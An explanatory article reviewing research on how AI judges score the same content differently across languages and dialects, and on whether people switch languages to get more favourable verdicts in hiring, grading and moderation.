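# Switching languages or dialects to get a more favorable judgment from an AI system

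## AI judges and the people who can choose a language

Language shopping means choosing the language or dialect of a text in the expectation that an AI system will judge it more favorably. It has become possible because employers now use AI systems to score job applicants, teachers use them to grade student work, conferences use them to help review papers, and online platforms use them to filter posts. Many of these systems give different verdicts on the same content when only the language changes. A person who speaks two languages, or both a dialect and the standard form of a language, can therefore sometimes choose between two verdicts.

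Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) describe how asynchronous interviews, in which applicants submit answers online without meeting an interviewer, are replacing live ones, and how employers now widely use AI to assess the answers. Imagine a call center in Delhi that asks every applicant to write, in English or Hindi, about a time they dealt with an angry customer. One applicant, fluent in both, writes a story about a late refund in each language, with the same meaning. A language model rates each version from 1 to 5 on four criteria and averages the ratings. Her English answer gets 3, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3.25, while her Hindi answer gets 3, 4, 4 and 4, which average 3.75. The call center interviews everyone who scores at least 3.5, so she gets an interview only if she sends the Hindi version.

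The numbers are made up, but a half-point gap is realistic. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found shifts of about that size on a five-point scale when they gave AI judges the same content in 23 languages.

### What an AI judge receives and returns

An AI judge is a language model, or a model trained to output scores, used to grade, rank, approve or reject something. Researchers often call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists what such a judge may receive: an instruction, a source text, the response to assess, a reference answer, and a rubric (written scoring criteria). At the call center, the instruction is to assess an applicant for customer service, the rubric contains the four criteria, and the response is the applicant's story. The judge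 can output a score, a label such as "pass", a ranking, a preference between two items or a written assessment.

Employers usually turn scores into decisions by setting a cut-off, often based on how many people they want to interview. This discards most of the information in the score. If the cut-off is 3.5, applicants who score 1.5 and 3.4 are both rejected, while one who scores 3.5 is invited to interview.

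Judging comes in two main forms. In pointwise judging, the model gives a single item a score or a pass/fail verdict, as at the call center. In pairwise judging, it chooses the better of two items. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used pairwise judging. Yin gave the model an instruction and two answers labeled A and B, and it returned A, B or "tie". Yin ran every comparison in both orders because a judge may favor whichever answer comes first.

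Suppose an AI judge adds half a point to every answer in Hindi. It will still pick the better of two Hindi answers and the better of two English answers, because the half point doesn't change the gap between answers in the same language. A developer who tests the judge only on same-language pairs will therefore miss the bias. But if Hindi and English answers face the same cut-off, some Hindi answers will pass that would have failed in English.

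Some AI judges are ordinary chat models that follow a written prompt. Others are reward models, which developers train to output a number for how good a response is. Developers mainly use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the chatbot toward responses that score well. Developers also use reward models as filters. The number has no natural scale, so a score of −4 means little without other responses' scores for comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested four prompted chat models and four reward models, and found language differences in both groups.

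### Languages, dialects and parallel texts

A lower-resource language is one with little text in AI training data. The number of speakers is a poor guide to this. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but a small share of the web pages that Zhou and colleagues used to measure resources. Papiamentu/o, the creole of Curaçao and Aruba, has perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 speakers, and the two islands spell it differently, which splits an already small body of text in two. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) reports that major translation systems added the two written forms only in 2022 and 2024.

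Variation within a language matters too. The standard variety is the form that schools teach and officials write in. Other dialects have their own consistent grammar and vocabulary. In African American English, for example, "she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is working now. A speaker of such a dialect who also speaks the standard variety has a choice much like the bilingual applicant's, although forms don't ask which dialect she would like to use.

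Code-switching means mixing two languages within one text, such as an English cover letter with a paragraph in Spanish. Linguists also use the term for changes between turns in a conversation and for shifts between dialects. How often people mix languages within a message depends on the setting. Bush and colleagues watched 42 students, most of them from Curaçao and Aruba, chat with an AI system and found mixing in only 1.6% to 3.2% of messages, even though four languages are part of these students' daily lives.

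To test whether a judge reacts to language, researchers need a parallel set, which contains the same items in several languages with equal content. Without one, a higher average score for Hindi applicants might simply mean that they wrote better answers. Parallel sets are hard to make because a good translator tends to correct mistakes. Yin had a language model translate 419 pairs of answers into Chinese and into a Chinese-English mixture, with instructions to preserve every mistake. If the translation had corrected the weaker answer, the judge could have had a good reason to change its choice. An automatic check then flagged 19 items as risky, and Yin repeated the analysis without them.

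Real applicants do not produce the same answers in two languages. Someone who answers in her stronger language will probably give a better answer, and a fair judge should score it higher. The call center case leaves out this difference in quality because its two versions are assumed to mean the same thing.

Research on how AI judges handle different languages is at an early stage. *Challenges and Recommendations* found 650 papers mentioning AI judges in the main archive of computational linguistics, but only 33 of them dealt with multilingual settings or lower-resource languages.

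### What can change language, and who controls it

Applicants can choose among the languages that the institution accepts. A call center may accept two languages and a journal only one. Dialect is harder to regulate, and most institutions do not mention it.

Advice is different because no institution stands between the user and the chatbot. When someone asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, the user alone picks the language of the question. That language may also convey information the user didn't mean to give. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) documents chatbots that treat the language of a question as a cue for the country and legal system it concerns. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who asks in Turkish about notice periods could therefore get a fluent account of Turkish labor law instead of German labor law.

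The employer, university, or software vendor that runs the AI judge controls its instructions, including the rubric. The person being assessed usually doesn't see them, but she may still change them indirectly if the software detects the language of her answer and loads a matching rubric.

Experiments do not always separate the language of the instructions from the language of the submission. When Zhou and colleagues tested prompted chat models, they supplied the rubric in the same language as the content, so both changed together. Differences between the rubrics, such as a Hindi version that reads more leniently than the English one, might explain some of the differences in scores. They probably don't explain the whole effect, because the reward models in the same study received no rubric and their scores still changed with the language.

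### Why a person might switch

Three people could send the call center the same Hindi answer for different reasons. The first writes in Hindi because it is her language. She gains or loses by it without knowing, and she didn't choose it with the AI system in mind. The same is true of people who choose a language to fit the topic. When the students in Curaçao and Aruba discussed food and local culture, the combined share of messages in Papiamentu/o and Spanish rose from 15% to 24%, although there were so few students that the difference could be chance. The Turkish speaker in Berlin is in the same position, and *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* points out that the user has to notice the mismatch but may know little about the institutions involved.

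Another applicant switches to be understood. There is good evidence for this, mostly from speech recognition. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. In Atlanta, 58% said they change the way they speak or code-switch when a system fails to understand them. A participant from the Gulf Coast said of talking to Siri, Apple's voice assistant: "I put on my white voice when I use it". These speakers wanted the machine to recognize their words, and nobody was grading them.

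The third applicant has heard that the software is kinder to Hindi, and picks Hindi for the score. Only she is language shopping.

A judge that sees only the answer cannot tell which of the three people wrote it, because they differ in what they believed and wanted. An employer who treated Hindi answers as suspect would mostly penalize people who were just writing in Hindi. The motives also overlap. An applicant whose words the system garbles will score badly, so trying to be understood is also a way to get a better verdict.

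### Evidence of deliberate switching

There is no direct evidence on how many people choose a language to get a better verdict from an AI system. The evidence that verdicts depend on language comes from experiments in which researchers translate texts and run them through models, without any applicants or students choosing a language. Research on how people behave when they know an AI system will assess them gives some reason to expect that people will switch languages for a better verdict.

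*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports the largest body of work, 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI system to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human. In one study, 1,789 participants ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they got into a research pool. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical attributes higher. A field test on the freelancing site Upwork had a similar result, although the platform did not allow proper random assignment. On a seven-point scale from intuitive to analytical, people described themselves as 4.41 on average under AI assessment and 4.02 under human assessment.

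Shifts of this size can change who passes. In another of the studies, Goergen and colleagues set a cut-off of 6 on a seven-point scale of analytical approach, and 27% of participants would have passed only under AI assessment.

A belief about what AI rewards seems to cause the shift. It disappeared when the researchers asked participants to write down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. Nobody had told the participants what the assessor rewarded, so they were acting on a guess.

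The 12 studies show that people are willing to adapt, but none recorded which language anyone chose, so they don't establish whether people would also switch languages. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* similarly reports that job seekers are more likely to exaggerate when an AI system interviews them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi on applicants who choose strategically between a human and an AI interviewer, a choice closely related to picking a language.

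The closest evidence of people switching languages to get a better judgment from an AI comes from Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), who analyzed Reddit discussions of AI job interviews and spoke with 17 people who had taken them for *Experience and Adaptation in AI-mediated Hiring Systems*. One, a doctoral student, said he tries to speak to these tools with an American accent because Siri and Alexa had struggled with his own. Another described the strain of masking an accent while knowing that it might lose him the job. Both were changing their speech with a job at stake, but they changed their accent rather than their language, and the doctoral student's stated aim was an accurate transcript.

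People who switch languages to get a better judgment also have to guess which language the AI favors, and they may well guess wrong. Two thirds of the students Bush and colleagues surveyed said they mainly used English with AI, though it was not the most common choice with family, with friends or at university. Bush and colleagues suggest that the students expected the chatbot to work best in English, which it probably does. Yet English was among the languages that AI judges scored most harshly in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, so an applicant who switched to English because she thought AI preferred it could lower her score.

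People may also fail to notice that an AI system's performance differs between languages. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) had bilingual writers compose two charity advertisements with an AI assistant, one in Spanish and one in English. Those who began in Spanish, where the assistant was weaker, used it less when they moved on to English. They applied their impression of the tool in one language to the other, whereas someone trying to choose the more favorable language would need to assess each separately. However, the study tested a writing assistant rather than an AI judge, and languages are much easier to compare when people can see two scores side by side.

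A small change to the experiment that Goergen and colleagues designed could settle much of this. Researchers would offer bilingual applicants two languages, tell a random half that an AI system will assess them, and record which language each person picks. They could also assure some applicants that the system understands both languages equally well and see whether they still switch, to separate the wish for a higher score from the wish to be understood.

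## How the same content scores in different languages, and why

Whether switching languages helps an applicant depends on how much a judge's verdict on the same content changes with the language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on parallel sets covering 25 languages. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, which was trained especially for multilingual use. They judged answers to reading questions, solutions to math problems, translations, summaries and lines of dialogue. Every item was the reference answer from a published dataset, so an ideal judge would have marked all of them correct in every language.

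To measure consistency, Fu and Liu treated each language version as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They report an average of about 0.3, but the values in their results table average only 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Kappa ranged from 0.03 for Aya Expanse grading math solutions to 0.54 for GPT-4o giving yes/no verdicts on summaries.

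These kappa values make the verdicts look less consistent across languages than they are. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading questions but had a kappa of only 0.14. A judge that accepts that many answers will give matching verdicts in two languages about 95% of the time by chance. GPT-3.5's kappa implies that its verdicts matched about 96% of the time. It rarely rejected an answer, but when it did so in one language, it usually accepted the same answer in another.

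Agreement with English was highest for European languages. On reading questions, Spanish and German verdicts matched the English ones with kappas between 0.30 and 0.61. On math, Llama 3.3's Telugu verdicts had almost no relation to its English ones (kappa 0.002). Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and Aya Expanse's multilingual training gave it no clear advantage. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised its kappa on reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32. Fu and Liu also tried a majority vote of three models, which was more consistent than the worst of the three in eight of ten tests but more consistent than the best in only two.

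### Which languages score higher

A low kappa shows that verdicts differ between languages, but not which languages benefit. To find out, Zhou and colleagues compared scores from eight judges across 23 languages. They used pairs of responses, one better than the other, from RewardBench and its multilingual version. They scored only the worse response in each pair, because the better ones tend to get high marks in every language, which leaves little room for scores to differ. Their results show how generously judges treat weak answers.

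The table gives average scores for seven of the languages. The researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to make them comparable, with zero as the model's average.

| Language | Four prompted chat models (1–5) | Four reward models (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
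| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The half-point gap among the chat models is between Hindi and Italian. Hindi scores well above every other language, and the remaining 22 span only 0.31 points. Some individual judges showed much larger gaps between languages. On the harder chat questions, Llama 3.1 gave the Hindi answers 4.04 on average and the English ones 3.01.

One exception was M-Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge in many languages. It gave safety items an average of 2.43 in English, 1.76 in Hebrew and 1.67 in Arabic. Someone who chose Hebrew because AI judges generally favor it would have scored 0.67 points lower on average with this model than in English.

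The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two orders are exact opposites. The association was weaker for the chat models.

Zhou and colleagues then set a single cut-off for all languages at the median reward-model score, so that about half of all answers passed, and compared the share accepted in each language. The gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 43 percentage points on the harder chat questions, 37 on safety items, 34 on ordinary chat and 20 on reasoning. One reward model accepted 23% of the safety responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian. One of these items asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse response went along with the premise. That response failed in English with a score of −4.51 and passed in Ukrainian with a score of 3.57.

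Two newer models behaved in much the same way. GPT-4.1-mini's average scores differed by up to 0.63 points between languages on safety items and 0.55 on the harder chat questions, with acceptance-rate gaps of 20 and 14 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, had larger score differences of 1.28 and 0.71 points and acceptance-rate gaps of 33 and 30 percentage points. Hindi and Hebrew were among the three highest-scoring languages in all four tests, and English was always among the three lowest. Both models, which Zhou and colleagues call frontier models, date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

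### Why tests on pairs miss the gap

Developers usually check a judge by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. The table shows how large a gap in acceptance rates this check can miss when a judge adds half a point to every Hindi answer. The scores are made up, the Hindi answers are translations of the English ones, and the cut-off for acceptance is 3.5.

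| Pair | English, better | English, worse | Hindi, better | Hindi, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Accepted | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The judge ranks every pair correctly in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy is 100% in each. Yet it accepts two of the eight English answers and six of the eight Hindi ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. The bonus is only half a point, but many scores are close enough to the cut-off for it to move them across.

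Real judges are less accurate than this one. Zhou and colleagues say that their judges exceed 90% pairwise accuracy, but their table shows averages between 80% and 91%, and one reward model scored only 56% on Hebrew chat. Some of the differences in acceptance rates could therefore come from judges being less accurate in some languages. Lower accuracy cannot explain all of the differences, because acceptance rates still differed by up to 34 points among the languages where pairwise accuracy was above 95%.

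### When answers in two languages compete

When a judge directly compares a Hindi answer with an equally good English one, the English answer usually wins. This is the opposite of what we would expect if judges added points for Hindi. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges exam questions with one correct and one wrong answer. One answer was in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They told the judges to ignore the language of the answers.

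The researchers measured preference by comparing two accuracy rates. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when that answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Swahili. If the judge were only weak at Swahili, both rates would be lower, because every comparison includes a Swahili answer. The 20-point difference means the judge leans toward the English answer whether or not it is right.

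When the question was in English, most judges leaned toward the English answer in most languages. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still chose English almost every time, M-Prometheus nearly always favored the other language, and Prometheus 2, an older judge, varied by language. M-Prometheus's apparent preference for English may therefore be partly a preference for answers in the question's language. Aya Expanse needs a different explanation. It may favor more familiar text, but the researchers tested this and found that familiarity explained only part of the preference.

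*Fairness or Fluency?* also compared judges' accuracy when both answers were in the same language. The judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. They were more accurate in Italian than in Chinese and Japanese, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues take as a sign that similarity to English matters as well as the amount of training text. The differences between languages were smallest in math and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics.

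### Newer judges on questions with known answers

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 study, provides the most recent figures. Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. The 2026 study compared it with GPT-6.1 and Qwen3.8-27B on 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. Each judge saw every question once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, and had to accept or reject the answer.

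| Judge | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 | 97.3% | 93.1% |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 | 89.9% | 68.8% |

These kappas can be used to compare the three judges, which all saw the same items. They don't show that judges have become two or three times as consistent since 2025, when the average kappa was 0.3. In 2025 every item was correct, so judges accepted most of them and chance agreement was high, which lowers kappa. Here half the answers were wrong, and chance agreement was only about 50%. Jev's kappa of 0.81 implies that two language versions got the same verdict about 90% of the time. On reading questions in the earlier study, GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict about 96% of the time, but its kappa was 0.14. The tasks and languages also differed between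 the studies.

Averages over all languages hide a steep drop in agreement with English in a few of them. Jev's Albanian verdicts matched its English ones 96.8% of the time, but its Yoruba verdicts matched only 77.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues class both languages as low-resource.

They also checked whether each changed verdict was a new mistake or a correction, since a judge may be wrong in English and right in Welsh. In the seven low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts changed from right in English to wrong, and only 1.4% changed from wrong to right. Most of the new mistakes, 8.25% of all verdicts, were wrong answers that Jev had rejected in English and now accepted. Only half the answers were wrong, so this happened to about one in six of the wrong answers. For GPT-6.1, the corresponding share of all verdicts was 1.03%.

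Qwen made the opposite mistake. In most cases where its verdict changed, it had accepted a correct answer in English and rejected it in the other language. This was true for high-, mid- and low-resource languages. On one question in Welsh, Jev accepted a wrong answer and Qwen rejected the right one, although both models had judged both answers correctly in English. GPT-6.1 judged both answers correctly in both languages.

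GPT-6.1 was the most consistent judge in these tests and also the most expensive. It cost 31 to 61 times as much as Jev, so a company that screens thousands of applications has a reason to use a cheaper judge like Jev.

GPT-6.1's consistency may also not carry over to other kinds of judging, because an exam question has one right answer, and a model that knows it can reach the same verdict in any language. Whether an applicant's story about an angry customer deserves a 3 or a 4 is a matter of opinion. Liu and colleagues also had the judges rate the quality of chatbot responses in 47 language varieties, with human ratings as the only standard. GPT-6.1's ratings had a correlation of just 0.30 with the human ones, and the other two judges' correlations were about the same. But those responses were not translations of one another, so the test cannot show whether a judge would rate the same response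 differently in another language. It is unknown whether the strongest current models still do that on matters of opinion.

### Do lower-resource languages score higher or lower?

Studies seem to disagree on whether judges score text in lower-resource languages lower or higher. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites four earlier papers for the claim that the scores are lower, while Zhou and colleagues found that they are higher. Part of the conflict is a matter of wording, because one of the four papers, the 2025 study by Fu and Liu, mainly found that verdicts in lower-resource languages are less consistent, not that they are lower. All of the items in that study were correct, however, so a judge that became erratic in some language could err only by marking correct answers down.

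This suggests that the direction depends on how good the answer is. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in 122 languages. The good items were reading tests written by people, each with a passage, a question and answer choices. The bad items mixed parts of different tests, so the question had nothing to do with the passage. In lower-resource languages, the judges gave good items lower scores and bad items higher ones, which narrowed the gap between them.

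Son and colleagues measured how consistently a judge separates good items from bad ones across languages. For each language, they divided the gap between the average scores of good and bad items by the largest such gap in any language, then averaged the results. A judge that separates good from bad equally well in every language gets 1. Commercial models scored about 0.8 or above, while open judges and reward models rarely scored above 0.6.

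One open judge gave a bad item a 1 in English but a 5 in Amharic, explaining that "the passage supports the clear question." It made the opposite mistake with a good item in Malayalam, writing that the question had no connection to the passage. The judge seems to have made up these reasons because it could not follow the text.

This would explain much of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse response of each pair, and worse responses should gain when a judge has trouble telling good from bad. The reward models' scores in their data were also most spread out in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, as one would expect if the judges distinguished less sharply among answers in those languages. Jev's tendency to accept wrong answers in low-resource languages also fits this explanation.

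Qwen3.8-27B fits this account less well, because it mostly rejected more correct answers and showed no matching tendency to accept wrong ones. The chat models' scores don't fit it perfectly either. On ordinary chat questions, the weak answers averaged 3.72 in English, already above the middle of the scale, and rose to 4.14 in Hindi, so they cannot have been drifting toward 3. They may have been drifting toward the judge's usual score, which is higher because good answers often get a 5. Scoring the better responses in all 23 languages would test this. If those also score higher in Hindi, judges are more lenient in that language, but if they score lower, judges are just worse at telling good answers from weak ones.

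Some of the lower scores reported may also be accurate, because chatbots write worse in languages with less training data. Unless researchers have the same texts in each language, they need human raters to tell bias from a real difference in quality. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4's scores with 20,000 human judgments in eight languages and found that GPT-4's tended to be higher. According to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations*, this leniency was strongest in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts, which supports the view that the same content scores higher in such languages.

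The quality of the translations is uncertain too. Zhou and colleagues say that professional translators produced the multilingual version of RewardBench, whereas Son and colleagues describe the same dataset as machine-translated and warn that machine translation can introduce errors. If the translators improved the weak responses, the higher scores would be deserved. That would fit the result for English, the only untranslated language in the set, which scored near the bottom. But French and Italian, which were also translated, scored just as low with the chat models, so these improvements cannot explain the whole pattern unless the translators made many more of them in Hindi than in French.

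*Fairness or Fluency?* reports that judges do worst in Swahili and Yoruba, meaning that they pick the wrong answer more often in those languages. This doesn't show that they score those languages more harshly or generously, because a judge can be less accurate in a language without giving higher or lower scores on average.

The choice of judge matters, but it can't fully explain the conflicting results, because one model shows both patterns. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Aya Expanse scored weak answers about half a point higher in Hindi than in English, averaged over the four types of task. In *Fairness or Fluency?* the same model strongly favored English answers over those in other languages. The studies used different content, chat responses in one and exam answers in the other, but the first scored answers individually while the second compared them. A judge scoring a Hindi answer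 alone may default to a generous score when it is uncertain, but if it also has an English answer, it can choose the one it understands better. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by having one judge evaluate the same items both individually and in comparisons.

The studies define "lower-resource language" differently. Zhou and colleagues use a language's share of web pages, which puts Hindi toward the low end of their 23 languages, while Liu and colleagues class Hindi as high-resource. The 23 languages include neither Swahili nor Yoruba. The higher scores therefore come from languages that current models can read reasonably well, and they may not extend to languages the models barely know.

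On this evidence, weak answers judged alone are the most likely to score higher in a language such as Hindi or Greek. Strong answers have less to gain and may score lower in a language the judge handles poorly.

### Uncertainty as a cause

Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges are lenient when they are unsure. A model that has seen little Hindi has only a vague idea of what excellent Hindi looks like, so it may hold an answer to a looser standard. They described the score of an answer *i* in a language *ℓ* as a sum of four parts:

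score(*i*, *ℓ*) = *f*(*xᵢ*) + *β* · NLL(*i*, *ℓ*) + *b*(*ℓ*) + *ε*(*i*, *ℓ*)

*f*(*xᵢ*) is the score the content would get if language made no difference. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how improbable the text is under the model, and *β* is how much each unit of NLL adds to the score. The term *b*(*ℓ*) is a fixed bonus or penalty for the language, and *ε* is noise. Suppose an answer's content is worth 3.0. In Hindi, the NLL term might add 0.3 and the language term 0.2, for a score of 3.5. In English, the NLL term might add 0.1 and the language term subtract 0.1, for a score of 3.0.

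A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and the token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6.

Researchers often average surprise over all the tokens in a text. Zhou and colleagues used the total instead, because models split unfamiliar languages into more tokens. Suppose an English answer has 100 tokens and its Hindi translation has 250, and every token has a surprise of 3. Both texts average 3, but their totals are 300 and 750. Since the content is identical, the researchers take the higher total to mean that the Hindi version is harder for the model. In their data for one reward model, the total was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English (9,441 against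 3,603), while the averages per token were nearly equal (34.0 and 33.5).

Languages with more total surprise did receive higher scores. Across all the reward models combined, the rank correlation was 0.81.

The average surprise of 33 per token is implausibly high, since a model guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would average about 12. Either the numbers are on an unstated scale or the calculation went wrong. Also, if the average is nearly the same in every language, the total is little more than a count of tokens, and Hebrew and Hindi answers might score higher simply because they contain more of them. *Challenges and Recommendations* notes AI judges' long-known tendency to favor longer answers, and the regressions by Zhou and colleagues do not include the number of tokens.

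Other measures of uncertainty avoid this problem. One reward model rates five qualities of each response separately, and the more those ratings differed in a language, the higher that language scored (a correlation of 0.73). For two of the chat models, Zhou and colleagues collected five written judgments of each item and measured how much their meanings differed. Languages with more variable judgments again scored higher (correlations of 0.68 and 0.65). Uncertainty therefore probably does go along with higher scores, despite the problem with the surprise figures.

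### What uncertainty leaves unexplained

If uncertainty were the whole cause, knowing the language would not improve predictions of the score once surprise is known. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fitted three regressions to each reward model's scores, one using surprise, one using language, and one using both. They then checked how much better the regression using both predicted the scores than the one using surprise alone.

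Adding language improved the predictions by more than chance would explain in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but the size of the improvement varied widely. For one model on the harder chat questions, surprise alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding language raised this to 20.5%. For another on reasoning tasks, surprise alone explained 21.9%, and language added only 2.6 percentage points. Most of the variation remained unexplained even with both, which is unsurprising because the regressions leave out answer quality.

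A second test compared answers within each language. If surprise itself raises scores, more surprising Hindi answers should score higher than less surprising Hindi answers. On the harder chat questions, one reward model scored the more surprising answers higher in all 23 languages, while another scored them lower in all 23. Surprise therefore can't have one general effect on scores, and something about each language as a whole must be involved.

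*Fairness or Fluency?* similarly found that, in direct comparisons, judges had only a slight tendency to choose the answer with lower perplexity, a measure based on the average surprise per token. For M-Prometheus comparing Chinese and English, the correlation was between −0.3 and −0.4. Language still predicted the choice after the researchers accounted for perplexity, most strongly for languages such as Yoruba.

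The two results support each other less than they seem to. If Zhou and colleagues are right that averaging per token cancels out the differences between languages, then perplexity could never have explained a preference for one language over another, and ruling it out proves little. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that their perplexity figures are noisy. This would make language look more important than it is, because any uncertainty they fail to measure shows up as an effect of language. The same objection applies to the first study.

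The language term *b*(*ℓ*) therefore stands for whatever remains unexplained. Differently worded instructions are an unlikely source. Reward models' scores shift between languages even without instructions, and when Liu and colleagues translated Jev's instructions from English into the language of each exam question, its accuracy barely changed, from 89.4% to 89.2%. The training data is a more likely source. A model that learned to judge mostly from English examples had many chances to learn what separates a decent English answer from an excellent one, but few to learn the same for Hindi. Zhou and colleagues recommend training reward models on preference data that is balanced across languages. Comparing a model trained that way with an otherwise identical one trained mostly on English would show how much of the language term comes from the training data.

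## What a person gains by choosing among languages

Judges score Hindi answers about half a point higher than English ones, but only on average. What one applicant gains by switching also depends on how well she writes in each language and whether she can see her scores before she settles on one. A simplified version of the equation from Zhou and colleagues keeps these things apart:

score(*ℓ*) = *q*(*ℓ*) + *b*(*ℓ*) + *e*(*ℓ*)

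Here *q* is the quality of what she writes in language *ℓ*, *b* is the judge's fixed shift for that language, and *e* is chance variation, which averages zero. "Chance" covers whatever she cannot predict about the score, even if the judge is not random. Zhou and colleagues ran their chat models at temperature zero, a setting that removes nearly all randomness from a model's output. An applicant could send such a judge the same Hindi answer ten times and get nearly the same score each time, but she might still be unable to predict the score for her English version.

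A person who knows the shift can use it with a single submission and without seeing a score, but she can benefit from chance variation only if she sees several verdicts and keeps the best. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless attributed to a named study.

### Using a known shift

The gain from switching is the difference between the two shifts, minus any quality she loses by writing in a weaker language:

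gain = [*b*(new) − *b*(usual)] − [*q*(usual) − *q*(new)]

Suppose the call center's judge adds 0.5 points to Hindi answers and nothing to English ones. An applicant who usually writes in English, and whose Hindi answers are 0.2 points worse, gains 0.3 by switching. Another applicant's Hindi answers are 0.7 points worse than her English ones, so switching would lower her score by 0.2. Someone who was going to write in Hindi anyway gets the full 0.5 points but gains nothing from having a choice. With more languages to choose from, the best is the one with the highest sum of answer quality and the judge's shift, which may not be the one the judge favors most.

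With machine translation, a person can benefit from switching to a language without being able to write it well. An applicant with rusty Hindi can write her answer in English and have software translate it, so the only loss in quality comes from the translation.

Few applicants will know for certain how a language shifts the judge's score. If an applicant thinks there is a 70% chance that the judge adds half a point for writing in Hindi and a 30% chance that it subtracts half a point, her expected gain is 0.2 points, which a 0.2-point loss in quality would cancel. Such doubt is reasonable because M-Prometheus gave low scores in Hebrew, which most other judges favored.

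A cut-off also limits how many people benefit. With a cut-off of 3.5, a gain of 0.3 points changes the outcome only for applicants who would score between 3.2 and 3.5 in their usual language.

### Keeping the best of several scores

Suppose an applicant writes equally well in several languages and the judge favors none of them. Picking one without seeing her scores gains her nothing on average. But if she can see her score in several of the languages before choosing, the best of them will usually be above average.

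If the scores vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03, and the best of ten 1.54. *Moments of Maximum* (Finch, 2019) gives exact formulas for up to five scores, including 1/√π for two. The figure for ten comes from the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. Going from four languages to ten adds about as much as going from two to four, so each extra language adds less than the one before.

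Real scores are not independent. A judge that dislikes the story about the late refund will probably dislike it in every language. To allow for this, split the chance variation into a part *S* that all languages share and a part *Z* that is separate for each language:

*e*(*ℓ*) = *σ* · [√*ρ* · *S* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *Z*(*ℓ*)]

*S* and the *Z*s are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, so each score has a standard deviation of *σ* and the scores in any two languages have a correlation of *ρ*. Switching languages leaves *S* unchanged, so the applicant can choose only among the values of *Z*. Her expected gain is therefore the expected gain for independent scores multiplied by *σ*√(1 − *ρ*). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed in general how results for equally correlated draws follow from those for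 independent ones.

With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5, so the best score among four languages is about half a standard deviation above average. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, she gains 0.2 points, less than half the gain from the known shift. The correlation probably varies between pairs of languages. A judge may well treat Spanish and Portuguese more alike than Spanish and Tamil, in which case adding a closely related language would increase her gain by less.

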